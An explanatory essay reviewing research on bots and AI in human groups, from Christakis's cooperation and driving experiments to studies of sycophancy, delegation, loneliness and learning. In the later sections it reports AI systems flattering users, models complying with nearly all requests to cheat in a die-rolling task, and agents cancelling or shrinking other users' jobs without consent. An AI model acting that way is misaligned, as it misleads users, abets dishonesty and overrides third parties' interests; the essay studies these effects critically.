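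Adding bots that always contributed made little difference to the decline, and so did adding tit-for-tat bots. This contradicts Christakis's claim in the 2023 essay that cooperative artificial partners made people kinder, at least if he meant this experiment. What helped was changing who played with whom. Some of the contributing bots acted as matchmakers, offering their human neighbour an extra chance to form or cut a tie with another person, which the neighbour could refuse. The results below come from eight groups per condition:

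| What the bots offered | Contributing in round 1 | Contributing in round 30 |
|---|---|---|
| No bots | 65.1% | 36.4% |
| A chance to form or cut a tie with a random person | 67.2% | 68.1% |
| A chance to form a tie with a contributor | 69.9% | 31.7% |
| A chance to cut a tie with a free-rider | 60.4% | 79.4% |

The payoffs explain most of this. A tie to a free-rider costs a contributor 5 cents a round and brings in nothing. Cutting it saves the money and leaves the contributor with a more generous set of neighbours, and people are more likely to contribute when a larger share of their neighbours do. Introducing people to contributors, by contrast, lets free-riders form ties with generous people too. Shirado and Christakis describe this strategy as harmful, but the groups that got it declined at about the same rate as groups with no bots. Their paper therefore shows that bots can fail to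 help, but not clearly that they can make a group worse.

The groups whose bots offered to cut ties finished highest, although they happened to start lowest, which may slightly exaggerate their rise. This mild form of ostracism thinned out the network in the early rounds, but people later formed new ties and ended with about as many as people in the groups without bots. By then, some free-riders had started contributing. The strategy still worked when the researchers told players which neighbours were bots and which suggestions came from the bots.

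In eight more groups, a single bot with five ties also raised cooperation. It cut its ties with free-riders and formed ties with contributors, then offered those contributors the chance to drop any free-riding neighbours. Once all of a person's neighbours were contributing, the bot offered to introduce them to another contributor. By the later rounds it was mostly making introductions, which had failed when bots made them from the start. Introductions seem to be safe once free-riders have fewer generous people to exploit.

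### Conversation and creative search

In *Vulnerable robots positively shape human conversational dynamics in a human–robot team* (2020), Traeger, Strohkorb Sebo and colleagues put a small humanoid robot at a table with three people. The four of them built railway routes on tablets for 30 rounds, and a round failed if any one of them did. In some groups the robot admitted its mistakes, told personal stories and made jokes, including one about a railway that is angry because people keep crossing it. In other groups it made only factual remarks about the game, and in the rest it said nothing at the end of each round.

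The analysis covers 153 people in 51 groups. With the confessional robot, each person spoke for an average of 254 seconds over the whole game, compared with 124 with the factual robot and 120 with the silent one. Most of the extra talk was directed at the other people rather than the robot. Participants also described these groups as more positive and more fun, though no more supportive. Both talking robots made the amount of speech more equal among the three people than the silent one did.

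The robot told stories and jokes as well as apologizing, so the experiment can't show that admitting mistakes is what loosened people up. It also can't support Christakis's claim in his 2019 essay that the robot helped groups "perform better". The robot changed how people talked, but it couldn't improve their scores because the researchers had rigged the game so that every player, including the robot, failed exactly twice. They made people fail by withholding track pieces they needed, and those people felt responsible.

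The laboratory later studied creativity in *Simple autonomous agents can enhance creative semantic discovery by human groups* (Ueshima, Jones and Christakis, 2024). In this study, 1,875 people in 125 groups of 15 searched for a secret word. It was one of 20,000 nouns, such as "shoehorn" or "fratricide", and other nouns scored more points the closer they were to it in meaning. Players made 25 guesses per game and saw their neighbours' latest guesses and scores. Each group played once with everyone alone, once as a network without bots, and once with each of three kinds of bot.

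Each of the two bots in a group picked a word from the guesses around it and passed it to the other bot, which showed it to people elsewhere in the network. One kind of bot picked the word most similar to the other guesses nearby, another the least similar, and the third a random one. If the guesses were "dog", "cat", "rat" and "desk", the first kind would pass on "cat" and the second "desk". In some groups the researchers also raised the scores of words around a decoy to mislead players.

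Networked groups made better guesses on average than people playing alone, but none of the bots improved on the network overall. The bots that relayed the most similar word helped only in some of the easier searches, with no decoy or one that affected fewer words. Even there, they improved the average guess, but the researchers found no significant benefit for the group's best guess, which the players' pay depended on. The bots also added ties to the network, which might account for some of the gain. This is the weakest of the four published results, and the paper's title is accurate only because it says "can".

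### Christakis's case for "dumb AI"

Christakis prefers simple bots. Ueshima and colleagues write that the bots "can afford to be dumb" because they are among smart humans. The people solve the puzzle, decide whom to trust or think of the words, while the bot only changes the situation they are in. A simple rule is also cheap, and he thinks people may be more willing to accept it because they can understand it. In May 2026 Human Nature Lab announced a podcast appearance in which he again discussed how a little artificial noise might help groups.

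The colour game and the matchmaking experiment are good evidence that a bot need not be clever to be useful, but designing the right one takes a lot of thought. Eight of the nine combinations in the colour game brought no clear benefit. Of the five kinds of bot that the 2020 paper tested in large numbers, only one raised cooperation above its starting level, and the researchers designed the successful single bot after seeing those results. The number of bots may matter as well. Using a mathematical model in *On the optimal integration of intelligent agents into network systems*, Fu, Chen and Christakis (2026) found that cooperation does best when agents make up an intermediate share of the population, so adding more can eventually be counterproductive.

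The experiments differ greatly from ordinary life. The colour game lasted at most five minutes. The 2020 game took about 24 minutes and paid an average bonus of $9.50, which is decent money for the time. But the partner a player dropped was a stranger with a made-up name, whereas in an office or a village it might be the boss or a cousin. The matchmaking bots also had perfect information about who had contributed, which is rare outside a game. Shirado and Christakis warn that bots which create tightly knit clusters might encourage groupthink.

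Scientific American's *Pushy AI Bots Nudge Humans to Change Behavior* quotes Iain Couzin, who studies group behaviour in humans and other animals, praising the colour game as a "deliberately simplified model" that gave the researchers control over the connections. Gächter, an economist who wrote a commentary on the same study, suggested varying the network and the incentives, since people may gain by ignoring the group's goal, an incentive the colour game did not include.

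Bots can affect a group even when people know they are bots. Labelling them made little difference in the colour game or the matchmaking experiment, and nobody could mistake the talking robot for a person. In both essays, however, players took the free-riding bots for people. Someone who knows that a selfish neighbour is a program might not conclude that selfishness has become normal, although the neighbour would do just as much harm.

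### From fixed rules to language models

None of the five experiments used a language-model agent, an AI system built on a large language model that converses and acts for a user. Ueshima and colleagues chose older language technology so they could control and interpret what the bots did, and left smarter bots to future research. The results therefore don't show whether language-model agents would affect groups in the same way, but the reasons the simple bots worked suggest where to expect similar effects.

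The matchmaking effect seems the most likely to carry over. It depends on which ties people get a chance to change, and it persisted even when players knew that a bot was making the suggestions. A language-model agent could also give reasons for its suggestions, which might make them more persuasive or more irritating.

The colour game is less encouraging, because its bots helped by being wrong now and then, and users generally want an agent to be right. An agent that always made the best move for its own user would act like the central bots with no randomness, which prolonged deadlocks. A capable agent might recognise a deadlock and make an odd move on purpose, but only if it had some reason to give weight to the whole group's result.

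Whom the agent serves matters even more in the public goods game. Christakis had to program his bots to free-ride. An agent instructed to earn as much as possible for its user might start free-riding by itself, since keeping the money earns more in every round. It might also contribute, if it predicted that the neighbours would repay generosity later. Its choice would depend on its training and instructions as much as on its intelligence.

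People at the table directed only about an eighth of their talk to the confessional robot, which spoke from a script. A language-model agent could respond to what they said, so they might talk more to it and less to each other.

Researchers could test several of these guesses by repeating the single-bot experiment with a language-model agent instead of the bot. In half the groups, they would instruct the agent to help everyone, and in the other half, to make one player as rich as possible.

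## Whether AI will change how people treat and teach one another

Christakis's larger claim about AI does not depend on any one kind of bot. In his Atlantic essay of April 2019, Christakis argued that machines will change how people treat each other, including people who never use the machines. His premises are roughly these:

- Cities, the printing press, the telephone and the internet changed how people live and communicate, but left the social suite intact.
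- AI could be more disruptive because it looks or acts like a person and people deal with it socially.
- People will carry habits from those dealings over to each other.
- The effects will reach others who never dealt with the machine.
- Evolution is too slow to give people innate capacities for living with machines.

He calls these effects social spillovers and compares them to a company polluting the water supply or someone smoking in an office. When people's actions affect others, society may step in. He points out that the law requires brake lights largely for the sake of the drivers behind. He wants researchers to study spillovers systematically and the public to discuss how to regulate them, and he thinks people may eventually need a new social contract with machines.

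In The Economist in December 2023, Christakis repeated the argument with new examples. Children who hear adults bark orders at Alexa may learn to talk to people that way. Some dating app users enjoy flirting with a virtual partner more than going on a date, which changes who is left for everyone else to meet. He also added experiments on driving and on delegating decisions to AI. He asked governments for more safety testing and closer checks on whether AI systems serve "human social interests", a more practical request than his earlier call for a social contract.

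Christakis's recent interviews cover benefits as well as harms. Human Nature Lab posted one on hybrid systems in April 2025. The topics listed for his interview with Sam Harris, *What Is Technology Doing to Us?* (2026), include how AI agents can improve cooperation and what humanoid robots will mean for society.

In 2019 Christakis wrote that people should be most concerned about the aspects of AI that affect the core of social life, by which he meant the traits that have enabled the species to survive. He also recalled that the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov had added a law forbidding robots to harm humanity but struggled to say how anyone could assess such harm. Christakis suggested that looking at social spillovers would help. His point about survival is a reason to take spillovers seriously, but neither essay's argument involves human extinction. He did not estimate the risk of extinction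 from AI, so the 2019 essay is not evidence that the risk is small, and spillovers could be worth studying whatever its size.

### Old technologies and slow evolution

Earlier inventions left the social suite intact only in the sense that people everywhere still have friends, fall in love and teach their children. A technology can change how much people use their capacity for friendship without changing the capacity itself. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which people who gave up social media did more with others offline. If a change in use counts as a change to the social suite, AI is not the first technology to cause one. No experiment on AI has come close to showing a loss of the capacity itself, which a stricter definition would require.

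The premise that people did not evolve to use AI is true but gives the argument little support, because they did not evolve to use telephones either. They adapted through customs and rules, which was possible because people learn from each other, an ability that is itself part of the social suite. Customs may not change fast enough this time, but that depends on the pace of AI rather than on genes.

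### Cars that swerve by themselves

Christakis's own best evidence concerns cars, not artificial companions. *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans* (Shirado, Kasahara and Christakis, 2023) reports an experiment in which 300 people drove small robot cars over the internet. Two cars set off from opposite ends of a single road, and each driver earned up to $1.50 a round for reaching the other end quickly. Leaving the road to let the other car pass cut a driver's speed by 75%. Each pair played ten rounds.

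This is the game of chicken. Suppose a driver gets 10 points for a clear run and 6 for swerving, and both drivers get nothing if they crash. A driver who expects the other to keep going should swerve. Drivers who take turns swerving average 8 points.

Now suppose the car swerves by itself at the last moment, and the driver loses only 3 points when it does. A driver who keeps going earns 7 if the other driver also keeps going and 10 if the other swerves early, while a driver who swerves early earns 6 either way. Neither driver has a reason to give way any more, so both keep going and earn 7.

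The researchers gave some pairs this autosteering, some autobraking, and some both. Autobraking stopped the car once before an obstacle. Half of the pairs in the main experiment could also send each other two messages, "Go ahead." and "Thank you!" The table gives the share of rounds in which drivers were taking turns.

| Assistance | Without messages | With messages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.3% | 24.7% |
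| Autobraking | 7.3% | 32.0% |
| Autosteering | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 5.3% | 5.3% |

Without messages, just one driver gave way in 34.6% of rounds. Autobraking raised that share to 48.6%, apparently because slower cars gave people time to work out what the other driver meant to do, while autosteering cut it to 4.7%.

But drivers with autosteering also crashed less and earned about 12 cents more per round. They even earned more than the pairs who managed to take turns, although the theory had predicted a collective loss. They did, however, lose the reciprocity. Shirado and colleagues treat the manual drivers' lower earnings as a 14.7% surcharge for the opportunity to reciprocate, but those drivers didn't choose to pay it, because the researchers assigned the cars at random.

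In another 15 pairs, the researchers switched autosteering off after five rounds, and the drivers did not give way significantly more often afterward. This suggests a lasting effect, but the sample is small and five rounds is not long to form a habit.

Christakis overstated these results in The Economist. He wrote that auto-steering and auto-braking had both eroded reciprocity, but auto-braking made people more likely to give way. He also wrote that crashes increased once people drove without assistance, but the paper reports that switching the assistance off made no meaningful difference to how pairs behaved.

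*Realism Drives Interpersonal Reciprocity but Yields to AI-Assisted Egocentrism* (Shirado, Shimizu and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up with 120 pairs of participants, compared physical cars with virtual ones. It found that the physical setting encouraged people to communicate and reciprocate, but that autosteering more than cancelled this out.

Christakis's argument is therefore stronger without the premise that AI acts as a social partner. A machine can change how people treat each other just by removing a reason for them to interact.

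### Manners, fairness and flattery

The evidence that people carry habits over from machines is more mixed. In *Can Conversational Agents Change the Way Children Talk to People?* (2021), Hiniker, Wang and colleagues had a voice agent teach 22 children aged five to ten that saying "bungo" would make it speak faster. Then the children's parents, and later a researcher they had not met, deliberately spoke very slowly. In response, 68% of the children tried "bungo" on a parent, mostly in a warm and playful way, and it became something of a family joke at home. Only 18% tried it on the researcher.

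So children do pick up ways of talking from machines, but they are choosy about where they use them. Picking up a nonsense word is also very different from picking up rudeness. Neuroscience News' *Are Siri and Alexa making us ruder?* describes a study of 274 adults that found no sign of voice assistants making them less polite.

An AI that treats people unfairly may do more damage than one that obeys them. *AI-induced indifference* reports four experiments with 2,425 people. Those who got an unfair share from an AI were later less likely to act prosocially towards other people than those who got one from a human. According to the paper, people blame an AI less for unfairness and then feel less desire to punish an unfair person. But the comparison group had been treated unfairly by a human, so some of the difference may come from the anger this provokes.

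The largest experiments concern flattery. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that, across 11 models, AI endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. They then had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with either a flattering or a non-flattering chatbot. Afterwards, the flattered group was about 25% more convinced of being right and about 10% less willing to apologise or make amends than the other group.

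Everyone in these experiments got either flattering or frank advice, so the results cannot show how much of the gap comes from flattery making people worse and how much from frank advice making them better. In a related experiment, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that the reply came from a person, and it had the same effect. A flattering friend would presumably do as much harm, but an AI is easier to reach at any hour.

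*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) instead compared a flattering chatbot with a neutral one. After one conversation, people who had talked to the flattering chatbot did not blame the other party more, or consider that party's perspective less, than people who had talked to the neutral one.

In a three-week study of 1,364 people, those who regularly discussed personal matters with a flattering chatbot rated their satisfaction with real-life company at 5.51 out of 7, while those who did so with a neutral chatbot rated theirs at 5.70. The first group spent no less time with other people. The difference in satisfaction is small, and it seems to come from the flattering chatbot making its users feel almost as well understood as the people in their lives did.

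Christakis had predicted part of this in 2019, when he wrote that commercial pressure would produce devices that make people feel better without helping them face painful truths. Users seem to want such devices. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try a flattering, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, 54.6% chose to continue with the flattering one.

### Handing decisions to agents

Delegation can make it easier to behave badly without feeling responsible. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues asked people to report ten private die rolls and paid them a cent for each point reported. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. The share fell to about 75% when they told a machine exactly what to report for each number, and to about 50% when they chose the examples it learned from. When they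 only set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", about 15% stayed honest. The researchers believe that giving vaguer instructions felt less like lying.

In The Economist, Christakis had described work from the same group in which dishonesty rose from 5% when people acted alone to 40% when they could delegate to a person, 50% with a machine and 88% with an AI agent that could decide to cheat. The 2025 experiments confirm that vague delegation is dangerous. But when participants wrote instructions in plain language, Köbis and colleagues found no evidence that they requested more cheating from machines than from humans.

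Human agents often refused to cheat, even though they lost money by refusing. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 98% of the requests for full cheating, and Llama 3.3 with 79%. Those models are old now. Adding an explicit ban to the user's instructions greatly reduced compliance, but a human assistant may object without one.

People may also behave worse towards someone who delegates decisions to AI. Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025) found that players in two-person economic games became less fair, trusting and cooperative when ChatGPT made the other player's decisions.

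When everyone delegates to an AI agent, the agents have to deal with each other. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single agent serving all users with teams in which each user had their own agent. In one setting, 4 to 16 simulated researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. A single Claude Opus 5 agent achieved 64% of the best possible result, while teams of Claude Opus 5 agents achieved 30%, even though they could message each other.

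As teams grew, fewer of their agents ever acted. For Claude Sonnet 5, the share that did fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. Agents built on the GPT and Qwen models often cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent. Teams of four and eight outperformed the single agent once they had a lead agent told to put the most valuable work first, which fits Christakis's view that groups need a mild hierarchy.

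Paliskara and colleagues show how delegation can leave people worse off, but because no real users took part, they don't show how those people would then treat each other. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) did mix people with agents. After a warning that others might follow a routing tip, the agents crowded onto one road and left the other nearly empty, and people increasingly took the emptier road. In groups of 15 agents and 5 humans, the agents' journeys averaged 80 minutes and the humans' averaged 44. The people adapted well, at least while most of the traffic was agents making the same mistake.

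### Time spent with people

Most people use AI for work and information rather than company, but even this may reduce their contact with others. Zhao and colleagues randomly assigned 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one. Over the two weeks, loneliness fell by about a tenth of a standard deviation more in the 14-day group, enough to move an average participant from the 50th to the 46th percentile for loneliness. The 14-day group also saw more people in person, felt better supported, and worked about as much as before.

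The result for time spent socialising is less clear. The average increase was not statistically significant, but the gap between the groups widened as the days went on. Among the 442 people who answered the last survey, the drop in loneliness persisted two weeks after people were free to use AI again.

There are several reasons for caution. Participants knew what they had given up, and they reported their own loneliness. More people dropped out of the one-day group (26%) than the two-week group (14%). If AI takes the place of human contact, those who used it most each day should have benefited most from stopping, but they did not. People who had been using ChatGPT for longer benefited more, and Zhao and colleagues think this may be because AI had become part of their routines.

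Even so, this is the best evidence for Christakis's general worry, because it comes from ordinary life and involves no special chatbot. It also suggests that he was wrong to emphasise humanlike machines. Few of these participants used ChatGPT mainly as a friend, but they had been asking it questions they might otherwise have asked a friend.

### Learning from machines

Teaching and learning are also part of the social suite, and AI can teach people well. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021. After programs overtook the best humans, the players made better moves. They also made more moves that nobody had played before, and these tended to be good. The timing suggests that the programs helped, though a before-and-after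 comparison cannot rule out other causes.

Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, found the opposite when the AI teaching people was less reliable. They asked people whether sets of faces looked more happy or more sad. People chose "sad" slightly too often, about 53% of the time, and an AI trained on their answers chose it about 65% of the time. Other people who saw that AI's answers became more biased, and more so than people who saw other humans' answers. But an accurate AI improved people's judgment.

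The quality of the teacher explains much of the contrast, but so does the learner's ability to check what they were taught. A Go player who copies a bad move is likely to lose the game, while someone who misjudges a face may never find out. Advice about a quarrel or a career is more like judging a face, because it is hard to check. If millions of people consult the same few models, they may all pick up the same error, much as the agents on the road all made the same choice.

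In 2019 Christakis was more worried about deliberate abuse of people's readiness to learn from each other. He cited a study of 5.7 million Twitter users in which people regularly retweeted malicious Russian accounts, some of them run by bots. He concluded that the bots had helped polarise the electorate. However, retweets alone cannot show that anyone changed their mind.

Even a perfect machine teacher could weaken the ties that people form by teaching one another. Some people who gave up AI told Zhao and colleagues that they had instead asked relatives for recipes or brainstormed with coworkers. According to Christakis, people seek out those who know things and reward them with prestige. A grandmother whose family gets its recipes from a chatbot loses some of that prestige, and her family may call her less often. Researchers could measure whether she also teaches less.

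### Machines that bring people together, and how to regulate the rest

AI seems to improve human relations most when it gives people an opportunity and lets them decide whether to take it. Autobraking gave drivers time to yield, and the matchmaking bots let players drop free-riders. Christakis also cites work by the political scientist Kevin Munger, whose bots replied to people who had sent racist abuse online and reminded them that their target was a human being. Under certain circumstances, the abusers used racist language less often for more than a month. Hiniker and colleagues mention a study in which a social robot led autistic children to speak and interact more with other people. Frank advice from a chatbot might likewise lead someone to apologise instead of sulking.

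The argument that AI will harm how people treat one another is based on its convenience. Asking an assistant is usually quicker than asking a neighbour, and a flattering assistant is more pleasant to talk to than an honest friend. Each choice makes sense to the person who makes it, and companies profit from making it easier. But the neighbour loses a visit, and someone the user has quarrelled with may never get an apology. These losses are externalities because they fall on people who didn't make the choice, so the comparison with pollution is fair.

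The comparison with pollution is less helpful as a guide to regulation. A regulator can measure a pollutant and set a limit, but two safety features in the same car had opposite effects on whether drivers gave way. Rules for AI in general would not account for that difference. Tests of particular products could detect it if they measured how users treat other people afterwards, and Christakis's 2023 call for more safety testing could easily include such tests.

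Christakis's social contract with machines is harder to make sense of, because a machine gains nothing by keeping one. Since the companies that build the machines have something to lose, they should bear the duties, just as carmakers are responsible for fitting brake lights.
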